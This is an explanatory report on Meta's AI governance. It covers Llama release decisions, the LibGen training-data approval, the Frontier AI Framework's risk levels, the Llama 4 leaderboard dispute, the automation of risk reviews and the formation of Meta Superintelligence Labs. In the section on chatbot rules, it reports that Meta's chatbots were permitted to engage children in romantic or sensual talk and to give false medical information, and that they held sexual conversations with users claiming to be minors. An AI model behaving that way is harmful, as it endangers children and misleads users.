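After the first LLaMA leaked in March 2023, developers wrote to Zuckerberg, Bosworth and LeCun asking for a version they could use freely, and Meta's leaders began to discuss the idea in weekly calls. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, describes the two sides. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, argued that an open Llama 2 would improve faster and more cheaply, which would help Meta catch up with its rivals. Other executives asked how Meta could charge for a model that customers were used to getting free, and worried about the legal consequences if somebody used it for a hacking spree.

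Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of GenAI, remembers Zuckerberg consulting people who were for, against and undecided. LeCun says Zuckerberg then broke the deadlock by saying "Okay, we're just going to do it". LeCun later told the story again at a Paris technology fair, this time with Bosworth as his main ally, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. LeCun wanted the release and may remember the debate in a way that favours his side, but Zuckerberg made the decision in both versions.

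Zuckerberg may have approved the first LLaMA too. According to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*, Meta's lawyers warned that an open model could get the company into more trouble with regulators, but Zuckerberg sided with LeCun. However, Meta vetted applicants for the first LLaMA, so GZERO may have confused that release with the later argument over Llama 2.

The Llama 2 red team plays no role in these accounts. Unfinished testing delayed the 34-billion-parameter version, but Meta seems to have decided whether a model was ready separately from whether to release it openly. Al-Dahle, whose group did much of the testing, told Goldman that his job was to build the best models and put them "in product at record speed".

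### The LibGen decision

Court filings document another GenAI decision in more detail, although it concerned training data and not a release. In July 2023 the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books without permission. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what happened in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025).

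In October 2022 Meta downloaded Library Genesis (LibGen), an online collection that includes pirated books, to see whether training on the books would improve Llama. If it did, Meta planned to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers generally didn't hold the necessary rights, some apparently ignored Meta, and only one proposed a price. In spring 2023, "following escalation to CEO Mark Zuckerberg", Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. Chhabria doesn't list LibGen as a source for the first two generations of Llama, so the decision presumably affected Llama 3.

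The judge relied partly on an internal memo that the authors' lawyers had obtained. According to the memo, after "escalation to MZ" the AI team was "approved to use LibGen". Locus (2025), a magazine about science fiction publishing, also quotes the memo's warning that news coverage of Meta using pirated data could weaken the company's negotiating position. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, employees rated the legal risk "medium-high" and discussed ways to reduce it, such as removing files clearly marked as stolen and never publicly citing LibGen as a source.

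The authors' lawyers interpret this as harshly as they can. *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) argues that Meta went to great lengths to hide what it was doing, and that it didn't need LibGen because it had also built models without it. The lawyers have also alleged that Zuckerberg approved the use of LibGen, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025). The quoted part of the memo is slightly less definite. It records only that the question went to Zuckerberg and that approval followed, though it would be surprising if anyone had approved it against his wishes.

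Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim in June 2025. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, but that these thirteen authors had made the wrong arguments. They can't appeal yet because he decided in July 2026 to wait until the question could be appealed together with other cases, according to Law360's regularly updated case page, *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023).

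The LibGen decision resembles a safety review in that staff rated a risk, listed mitigations and sent the question upwards until someone approved it. So GenAI didn't settle every difficult question itself, and Zuckerberg was willing to get involved in something as detailed as the choice of a dataset. But the risk was of lawsuits and bad publicity for Meta, and the mitigations were mostly ways to make these less likely. The filings don't show whether Zuckerberg or a manager in GenAI would have dealt with a worry about bioweapons or self-harm, because lawyers in a copyright case had little reason to ask for red-team reports.

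### Open by default

By July 2024, when Meta released its largest Llama 3 model, Zuckerberg no longer treated openness as something to debate for each generation. That month he published a letter arguing that open source was the way forward for AI. As Goldman describes it, much of his case was commercial. Zuckerberg wrote that giving Llama away didn't undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to their models. He also wanted to keep Meta from ever depending on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's and Google's app stores.

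These reasons don't depend on what a particular model can do, so they applied to Llama 4 before Meta had finished training it and would apply equally to a much more capable successor. Meta repeated the commitment in its February 2025 policy on catastrophic risk, writing that it intended "to continue to openly release models". Anyone at Meta who thought a model was too dangerous to publish therefore had to argue for an exception to a strategy that the chief executive had announced under his own name.

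Zuckerberg and his allies also argued that open models were less risky than closed ones. Others who knew him disagreed, including Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook with him and later became a major funder of AI safety work. Moskovitz told Goldman he wasn't against open models but didn't think it appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions". In November 2024 Reuters reported that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama.

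### The Frontier AI Framework

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish their rules for testing advanced models for severe risks and for dealing with what they found. Meta published its rules, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit that served as the deadline. By March, twelve companies had published such policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

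The Meta framework divides the work into three stages:

1. Anticipate. Staff predict what a planned model will be able to do and choose comparable models from Meta and other companies as a reference. If they expect the new model to go well beyond these, they work out in advance how someone might cause a catastrophe with it.
2. Evaluate and mitigate. People from several departments, which might include engineering, legal and policy, assess the risks. Testers check an early version of the model for the abilities an attacker would need. If they find them, they test further, for example with an uplift study, and Meta adds safeguards.
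3. Decide. The research or product team reviews the residual risk, with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed". The leadership team then asks for more testing, asks for more safeguards or approves the release.

Under this process, testers had no right to block a model. They supplied evidence, and the main reviewer of that evidence could be the team that had built the model. A separate footnote leaves the final assessment of uplift to "senior-level decision-makers", who may or may not be the leadership team. In Meta's 2026 version, the Chief AI Officer makes the final decision.

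The tests looked for progress towards six catastrophic outcomes. Three were cyberattacks: breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help, finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in popular software, and running large-scale scams from start to finish. The other three involved chemical or biological weapons, ranging from people with little skill obtaining known weapons to well-funded groups making new biological agents. For each outcome, Meta wrote at least one threat scenario describing part of what an attacker would have to do. The results would put a model at one of three levels.

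| Level | What the model does | What Meta would do | Who could use it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enables a threat scenario, in a way Meta can't mitigate for the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | Gives significant uplift towards a scenario, but doesn't enable one | Not release it, and try to reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
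| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift | Release it, with safeguards that depend on the test results | Depends on the release plan |

A model "uniquely enables" a scenario if the scenario would not happen without that particular model. This test is demanding because Meta's model isn't critical if an attacker could do the same thing with a competitor's model or by hiring an expert.

Even a critical rating wouldn't necessarily end a project. Meta would first pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If a model could guide amateurs through making a pathogen but they still had no way to spread it, Meta would add spreading it to the threat scenarios and test the model again, which could lower the rating to high. Development would stop for longer only if Meta found no remaining barrier and no adequate safeguard.

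### How Meta might have classed a dangerous model

In one of the framework's scenarios, small groups with low or moderate skill can "consistently execute" complex biology laboratory protocols. Suppose Meta asks such groups to complete a harmless protocol of similar difficulty. The table gives invented success rates for groups with and without the model, and the level that would probably follow.

| Case | Without the model | With the model | Likely level |
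|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 10% | 40% | High |
| Hosted by Meta, with filters and safety tuning | 10% | 12% | Moderate |
| Open weights, after an attacker removes the safety tuning | 10% | 40% | High |
| A competitor's similar model is already available to everyone | 38% | 40% | Moderate |
| A much stronger model, with no effective safeguards | 10% | 95% | Critical |

In the first case, the model helps a great deal but most groups still fail, so it gives significant uplift without enabling the scenario. Meta shouldn't release it as it is. Whether a rise from 10% to 40% is significant is a matter of judgement, though, because the framework doesn't set a number. Meta wrote that the science of testing wasn't yet good enough to set one.

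Hosting the model could solve the problem, since Meta's filters would be hard to avoid, but open release probably wouldn't. Meta promised in its framework to test models in a way that accounts for how it would release them and how attackers might enhance them. The framework doesn't mention removing safety tuning, but any serious application of that promise would have to test for it, because removal costs so little. On a strict reading, then, Meta could offer this model through its own apps but not publish the weights.

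In the fourth case, the comparison group can use "existing AI models" as well as textbooks and the internet, as in Meta's definition of an uplift study. The new model is as dangerous as in the first case, but it adds only two percentage points to what people can already do, so Meta could release it. This is partly reasonable, because withholding the model would protect few people if an equally good one were freely available. But if every company measures against its competitors, dangerous abilities can spread through a series of releases that each look harmless. The competitor's model may also be hosted, with filters and monitoring that an open version of Meta's model would lack.

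### Could the framework have stopped a release?

The framework's main strength is Meta's written commitment to withhold models that would be too dangerous to publish. Seven months earlier, Zuckerberg had presented open release as the company's strategy. METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight of the twelve companies' policies and conditions for halting development in seven, with Meta's included in both counts. Starting from outcomes also helps, because a rule against good knowledge of biology, which is useful to students and doctors, would block many harmless models.

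But the thresholds were very high, especially for cyberattacks. The corporate network in Meta's scenario is fully patched and follows best security practices, and the attack must be completely automated and either quick or much cheaper than hiring criminals. A model that could break into hospitals running outdated software could do enormous harm without meeting that description. It might still have reached the high level, since some of the same abilities would help against a better-defended target. That would have depended on how senior decision-makers understood "significant".

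The safeguards were vague too. Meta's examples were fine-tuning, filters against misuse, checks on sanctioned users, geographical restrictions and gradual release. An attacker can undo fine-tuning, and the others are mostly useful for hosted models or before the weights are public. Meta could also have avoided the critical level by narrowing the planned deployment. A model that would be critical if anyone could download it might not be if only Meta's staff could use it, so development could continue. This may be reasonable, but it means development would stop much less often than the phrase "stop development" suggests.

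The framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons until Meta added loss of control in 2026. METR's comparison shows that Google DeepMind's policy covered models that deceive their developers, and that several companies covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR also found clear commitments on when to test in nine policies, but not in Meta's. The framework was voluntary, so Meta could change it at any time.

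### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick on 5 April 2025, two months after publishing the framework. The dispute that followed was about the models' quality rather than their safety, but it matters here because whoever approves a release depends on test results from the people who built the model.

Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. In *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*, Tsai quotes The Verge's account of how researchers reading Meta's documentation then noticed that this version of Maverick wasn't the one people could download.

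LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The version Meta had entered wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the version developers could download ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it, below several models that had been out for months.

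Meta hadn't broken an explicit rule. Despite its headline, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena didn't forbid customised models and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. Meta replied that it experiments with all sorts of versions. But most people who saw the score would have assumed it belonged to the model they were about to download.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of LMArena's data, reports that Meta had also tested 27 private models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, or 43 counting the image leaderboard. Google, the next most active company, tested 10 on the main leaderboard. Testing many versions and publishing only the best score exaggerates a model's ability, even if nobody cheats. If 27 equally good models were each scored with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

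A more serious accusation was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions, which would have made its scores on other benchmarks close to meaningless. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reports that the rumour apparently began with an anonymous post on a Chinese website by someone who claimed to have resigned from Meta over it. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Al-Dahle called the claim "simply not true". Nobody seems to have produced good evidence for the accusation.

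In January 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises the interview. LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, which fits what happened on LMArena but isn't the same as training on test questions. The public evidence largely supports him, though his word alone wouldn't prove much, because he hadn't run the Llama 4 project and was on bad terms with its successors.

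LeCun added that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. If that is right, Zuckerberg probably didn't know how the team had chosen its benchmark scores when Meta published them. There is no evidence that anyone selected Llama 4's safety results in the same way. But Meta's leaders also relied on GenAI for much of their evidence about safety, and a poor safety result could have delayed the launch, just as a poor benchmark score could have embarrassed GenAI.

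### Did Meta apply the framework to Llama 4?

Meta may not have considered Scout and Maverick subject to the framework. The introduction applies it to models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models, but the definition at the end covers only models that exceed them. Meta compared Maverick with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were not their makers' strongest models. It made bolder claims for the unfinished Behemoth, which it said beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. Under the narrower definition, Behemoth might have counted as frontier AI while the two released models did not.

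The framework also didn't require Meta to publish the risk level it assigned to a model. Meta promised to keep sharing information through model cards and research papers, but it didn't promise to publish the risk assessment or the leadership team's reasons. It is unclear whether Meta published a framework assessment of Llama 4. Since the framework allowed open release only at the moderate level, Meta's leaders must have either judged that Scout and Maverick gave no significant uplift or decided that the framework didn't apply to these models.

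## Who reviewed Meta's AI products before launch, and what did automation change?

Until early 2025, specialists from across Meta reviewed new features in its apps, including those built on Llama, and could hold up a launch. These reviews were separate from Llama's training and from Meta's policy on catastrophic risk. Meta has since automated most of them and given product teams the final say over privacy risks. Many reviewers objected, but automation doesn't seem to have caused the worst known failures of Meta's chatbots. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved rules that let the chatbots flirt with children. According to internal documents in a New Mexico lawsuit, Zuckerberg had also approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned about.

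### What the privacy regulator required

The legal basis for much of this work is a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 privacy agreement with the agency. Facebook paid a record $5 billion and accepted stricter terms. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires the company to review any new or modified product that uses personal data before introducing it. The company must assess the risks to the data, the safeguards against them, and whether users get enough notice. It must also record a decision, such as approval, approval with conditions or rejection.

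Riskier projects need a longer written report, called a Privacy Review Statement. Anything directed at minors is in this category. If Meta wanted to launch an AI companion for teenagers, the statement would have to cover:

- what personal data the companion would collect, and how Meta would use, keep and share it;
- how Meta would inform users and, where necessary, get their consent;
- the risks to the data, and the safeguards against them;
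- any other safeguards that Meta knew about but didn't adopt, with its reasons.

The privacy review required by the FTC's order wouldn't have to cover whether an AI companion might flirt with a 13-year-old. The order uses "integrity" to mean protecting data from corruption or unauthorised destruction, while Meta's staff use it for work on violent posts, falsehoods and other harmful content. The order therefore gave legal backing to the privacy reviewers, but not to colleagues who checked for other kinds of harm.

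The order also protects Meta's chief privacy officer for product, a post it names. Michel Protti holds that post and runs the company's product risk and compliance organisation. Meta can remove the holder only if a majority of a committee of independent directors agrees. Nobody working on Llama's safety seems to have had similar protection. Compliance officers send the chief executive a report on the reviews every quarter, and an outside assessor examines the whole programme every two years. Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company is complying, according to Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020).

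But the FTC's order left Meta a lot of freedom. It doesn't require a person to carry out each review, and it doesn't guarantee reviewers a veto, because a review can end in either a decision or a recommendation. The FTC's 2023 *Commission Order to Show Cause* proposed much tougher terms. Meta would have needed the assessor's written confirmation that its privacy programme had no material gaps before releasing anything new. The two sides are still arguing about who oversees the settlement. In November 2026 Meta's lawyer told a judge that only the federal court has that power, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

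### How reviewers lost the power to delay a launch

Meta's job advertisement for a *Privacy Program Manager, AI Product* describes how the company reviewed AI features. The manager would learn about a product from the people building it, bring in legal, public policy, marketing and security staff, and try to get everyone to agree on how to reduce the risks. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an investigation for the US broadcaster NPR, reports that product teams couldn't send an update to billions of users until risk assessors had approved it.

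Meta (2025) wrote in January that it was reviewing an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month. Executives thought the reviews slowed launches. The next month, an internal post announced that privacy teams would have less authority to delay a product. Product teams would decide which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product, according to The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases*. According to Social Media Today, Meta also planned to reconsider some decisions it had made on privacy grounds.

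Automation followed in the spring. Allyn and Bond obtained internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments. The new process works like this:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases an AI system gives an "instant decision", which identifies the risks and lists requirements for dealing with them.
3. The product team checks that it has met the requirements, and can then launch.
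4. A person reviews the project if it involves new risks or the team wants more advice, but this no longer happens by default. The product team makes that choice.

A team adding memory to a chatbot might now receive one of Meta's standard requirements within seconds, such as deleting a user's data within a set time if the user asks. Previously, the team would have waited for a reviewer. Meta audits these automated decisions.

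Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human experts for new and complicated issues. That could fit the 90% figure. If Meta automated 90% of 1,400 monthly reviews, people would still handle about 140, and many of the other 1,260 would probably cover small changes to existing features. But Allyn and Bond also found that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, and it is hard to see how every decision in those areas could be low-risk.

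Under the new process, the product team, which wanted to launch, often decided whether its own project was low-risk. Zvika Krieger, who had directed Meta's Responsible Innovation team until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger had seen self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta writes in its *Privacy progress update* that privacy is a core part of how it evaluates its engineers. Both may be true, but Meta would notice a missed launch date at once and might not discover a privacy fault for years.

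One employee close to the reviews called automating them "fairly irresponsible", because the reviewers' job was to imagine how things could go wrong. A former executive expected that launching products faster, with less opposition, would cause more harm. Another former employee thought the plan would hurt Meta itself, because outsiders examine each of its launches closely and regularly find problems that the company should have taken more seriously.

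EPIC, a US privacy organisation, argued that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact, and that assessing them requires experts from several disciplines. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could cut duplicated work and was necessary for a company that wanted both speed and quality, as long as people checked the results. Krieger also saw room for some automation, so he and Harbath disagreed mainly about how much Meta should automate.

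Users in the European Union may have noticed less change. According to an internal announcement, decisions about products and data in the EU would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, where European rules on online platforms apply.

### The job cuts of October 2025

On 23 October 2025 Meta told its risk staff that it was eliminating jobs because technology could now handle routine work. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) draws on Business Insider's report of Protti's memo, which didn't give the number of jobs cut. The New York Times put the total at more than 100, mostly people who reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). *Meta to replace manual reviews with automation in new restructuring move* (Srivastava) reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the cuts and the memo. These cuts were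 separate from the roughly 600 that Meta made in its superintelligence division the same week.

Protti wrote that moving away from "bespoke, manual reviews" had made compliance more accurate and reliable. AI would now review low-risk updates, and people would audit them later. People would still review products with high or new risks. The Week mentions another likely motive, executives' frustration with reviewers who slowed development. The compliance blog Radical Compliance, in *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, noted that the affected teams seemed to be those doing the work the FTC settlement required, which Meta still has to do with fewer people.

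Meta has automated more of the review process since then. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) announced in March 2026 that Meta was turning its Privacy Review into a broader Risk Review covering privacy, safety and security. An AI system fills in forms that used to take experts hours, and scans proposals and code for problems during product development. Protti wanted manual work to be "the fallback — not the default". In most cases AI does a first pass and experts check its accuracy, though Protti didn't specify whether they check every decision or only a sample.

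It helps to find problems while engineers are still writing the code, because they are much easier to fix then. Meta also now reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, nearly 30% more than in January 2025. Senior experts review new kinds of AI product that its existing requirements don't cover, and their decisions become requirements for later products. But Meta doesn't seem to have published how often its auditors find that an automated decision was wrong, so outsiders can't judge whether the reviews have become better or only faster.

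### The rules for Meta's chatbots

Meta's internal rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", covered Meta AI, the assistant built on Llama, and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In more than 200 pages, it set out what staff and contractors should accept from the chatbots when building and training them. Reuters revealed the document in August 2025, and Meta confirmed that it was genuine.

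Under the standards, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes that chatbots were not allowed to describe sexual actions to a child during role play, but The Decoder reports that the examples of acceptable replies included calling an eight-year-old's body a "treasure". The standards also allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to a Reuters report carried by Global News.

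Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* reports that, according to the document containing the rules, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. All of these departments could presumably have objected, but it is unclear whether each of them read the whole document, or who wrote the passages about children.

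Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were inconsistent with company policy and should never have been allowed. It is less clear what happened to the passages on race and medical information. Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers.

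Stone's explanation is less convincing because the problem was not new to Meta. The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that the company's chatbots held explicitly sexual conversations with users who claimed to be minors, but the passages were still in Meta's standards in August. Senator Ed Markey had urged Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its AI chatbots altogether. After the Reuters report, he repeated the request in a letter published by his office and called the approval of the standards shocking. The FTC opened an inquiry into the effects of AI chatbots made by seven companies, including Meta, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

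### What the New Mexico filings reveal about AI companions

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. His office later asked for internal records about AI chatbots. Meta argued that the records were irrelevant to the case and didn't fully produce them, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. The state did obtain some emails and messages, which became public in a court filing on 26 January 2026.

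According to Reuters, the internal documents show that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the companions could engage in sexual interactions. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its integrity staff's recommendations. Storyboard18 reports that safety staff had repeatedly raised concerns about presenting chatbots as companions at all.

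Some of the most quoted messages are about a different danger, that adults would create romantic companions with the character of a child. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that making and marketing such a product was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, wanted to block adults from creating these companions because "it sexualizes minors". The Western Journal, a conservative news site, quotes both from The Guardian's account of the filing. It also quotes a summary of a February 2024 meeting, according to which Zuckerberg wanted to present the subject in terms of choice and "non-censorship".

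The meeting summary suggests that Zuckerberg preferred fewer restrictions, but it is someone else's description of his position and doesn't establish that he rejected Sinha and Davis's recommendations about adults creating childlike companions. The evidence that he overruled safety staff is stronger on minors' access to companions, because the documents attribute the approval to him. Even so, the state's lawyers chose which messages to include. Stone accused them of "cherry-picking documents" to give an inaccurate picture, and Meta denied the claims, as IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* also reports.

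The trial opened in February 2026. Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company had deceived nobody because it had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that some harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). The jury disagreed, finding 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposing the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In a second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, an ongoing harm to the community that a court can order someone to stop. He compared the platforms to factories, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

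Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and make five years of changes. That brought the total to $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts at about $60 billion. New Mexico had also asked for a court-appointed monitor, paid by Meta, with the power to investigate the company's internal systems, according to Fortune (2026). The outcome summary in the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) lists public progress reports to the court twice a year, but no monitor.

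That summary doesn't mention AI chatbots in either the state's claims or the changes Biedscheid ordered. The case brought the companion messages to light, but the verdict was about Facebook and Instagram as social networks, not about whether Zuckerberg overruled his safety staff. The case was also separate from two larger ones. In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for $17 billion, on terms that Greene (2026), in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, considers harmful to all internet users. In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

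### Who made the decisions about chatbots?

The people training Llama probably had the least say over what chatbots could discuss with minors. They could have tuned the model to refuse any romantic conversation with someone who seemed to be a child, but the company's written standards permitted some of these conversations. Engineering staff approved those standards jointly with the legal and public policy departments, so the technical side shares some of the blame.

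Some policy staff approved the chatbot standards, while two others, Sinha and Davis, whose jobs were specifically about safety, argued for tighter limits on companions. Both seem to have had only an advisory role. Zuckerberg appears from the internal documents to have decided whether minors could use the companions at all, and he had also made the decision to release Llama 2 openly. It is not publicly known whether Protti's reviewers ever examined the companions or tried to hold them back.

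The decision on companions dates from early 2024, about a year before Meta automated most of its reviews, and people approved the chatbot standards too. Keeping human reviewers would therefore not have been enough to prevent either failure. Automation could make a similar mistake harder to catch, because an AI system that checks products against approved requirements will pass a bad product if the requirements are bad. A human reviewer might question a rule that allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child. However, Stone said the passages contradicted Meta's other policies, and a good AI system might be better than several busy departments at checking a 200-page document against them.

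## How was Meta Superintelligence Labs put together, and what happened to the Llama group?

Meta put its superintelligence division together through a series of reorganisations between 27 May and 19 August 2025. By the end, the group that had built Llama no longer existed, and a new lab led by people from outside Meta was training the company's largest models. The teams that Meta called "Trust" had joined the group that turns models into products.

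### Cox divides GenAI

Chris Cox, the product chief, announced the division of GenAI in a memo to staff on 27 May. According to Axios, Connor Hayes took charge of the AI products team, which ran the Meta AI assistant, the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and AI Studio, a tool for making custom chatbots. Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel became joint heads of AGI Foundations, which worked on the Llama models, reasoning, voice and multimedia. Frenkel had been a vice president of GenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Reorganizes GenAI Team to Accelerate Product Rollouts*. One multimedia team moved from FAIR to AGI Foundations, and the rest of the research lab stayed separate.

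Cox wanted to "give each org more ownership while minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". Dividing teams this way probably helps a company launch features quickly, but it can make some safety problems harder to fix. Al-Dahle had run both the model and the assistant. After the split, if the assistant's team found a fault that only retraining could fix, it had to ask a different organisation, and the two had no common boss below Cox.

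This arrangement lasted less than five weeks.

### Wang arrives

Zuckerberg had been considering a more drastic change since April. Shortly after Llama 4's poor reception, he messaged Alexandr Wang to ask if he had time for a call. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Witman takes this account from a podcast Zuckerberg and Wang recorded in October 2026. The memo's first two principles were that a few excellent people matter more than a large staff and that one should be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said he was "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4" and was ready to rebuild the team.

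In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Wang's company, Scale AI, and Wang joined Meta as Chief AI Officer. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes the investment as a 49% stake without voting rights. Goldman pointed out that Wang wasn't a computer scientist, and thought his appointment might not please Meta's many AI researchers.

In a memo of 30 June, which Fortune (2025) published in full, Zuckerberg put AGI Foundations, the AI products team and FAIR into Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), under Wang. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the programming site GitHub, would help Wang lead MSL and would run its work on products and applied research.

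Zuckerberg's memo left the Llama group in place. He wrote that he was excited about Llama 4.1 and 4.2, and that Meta was "committed to continuing to build out these models", which powered an assistant with more than a billion monthly users. In parallel, a small new group would start research on the next generation and try to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". He named eleven researchers who had recently joined Meta from other companies, and planned to ask several people already on its AI teams to join the new lab too. Meta would therefore have two groups building language models, as FAIR had a few years earlier.

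Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg. This removed Cox from overseeing generative AI, according to the Financial Times' *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. Meta replied that Cox "remains heavily involved" in its broader AI work, including the systems that recommend posts.

In late July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, chief scientist of the new group. Wagner (2025), in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*, reports that Zhao would work under Wang. Yann LeCun, who remained chief scientist at FAIR, would also work under Wang. Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had co-founded the new lab and been its lead scientist "from day one", so the appointment mostly formalised a job he was already doing.

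### The August memo

On 19 August Wang divided MSL into four groups. Field (2025), in *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, quotes his memo at some length:

- TBD Lab, under Wang himself, would be "a small team focused on training and scaling large models". Its work included pre-training, reasoning and post-training.
- FAIR would become "an innovation engine for MSL". TBD Lab would use many of its ideas in large training runs.
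- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, would bring research on products closer to the people developing them.
- MSL Infra would build the computing clusters, data systems and software tools for the other groups.

Wang also dissolved AGI Foundations. Glover (2025), in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again*, reports that its staff moved to the product, infrastructure and FAIR groups, and that the memo didn't mention TBD Lab as a destination. Some Llama researchers may have joined the lab earlier, since Zuckerberg had planned to recruit inside the company. But it seems that most of the people who had trained Llama would not train its successor. Much of Meta's practical knowledge of Llama's safety tuning, including what had gone wrong with it, was probably now outside the lab that would need it.

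All four group leaders reported to Wang, according to *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025). This looks like a small demotion for Friedman, because the June memo had described him as Wang's partner in leading the division.

The Financial Times found that Al-Dahle no longer headed any team. Chang and Wang's *Meta restructures AI lab into four units, eyes potential job cuts* reports that he and Frenkel moved to "strategic projects" under the Chief AI Officer, and that Hayes had already gone to Threads, Meta's text-based social network. Glover, however, lists Frenkel as joint head of MSL Infra with Aparna Ramani, while Chang and Wang name only Ramani. Frenkel may have both worked on strategic projects and helped lead MSL Infra.

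The table shows where GenAI's main functions went. Some entries in the middle column are unclear because Axios' account of the May memo doesn't mention those functions.

| GenAI function | After 27 May 2025 | After 19 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training the main language models | AGI Foundations (Al-Dahle and Frenkel) | TBD Lab (Wang) |
| Reasoning | AGI Foundations | TBD Lab |
| Voice and media | AGI Foundations | Products and Applied Research (Friedman) |
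| Meta AI assistant | AI products team (Hayes) | Products and Applied Research |
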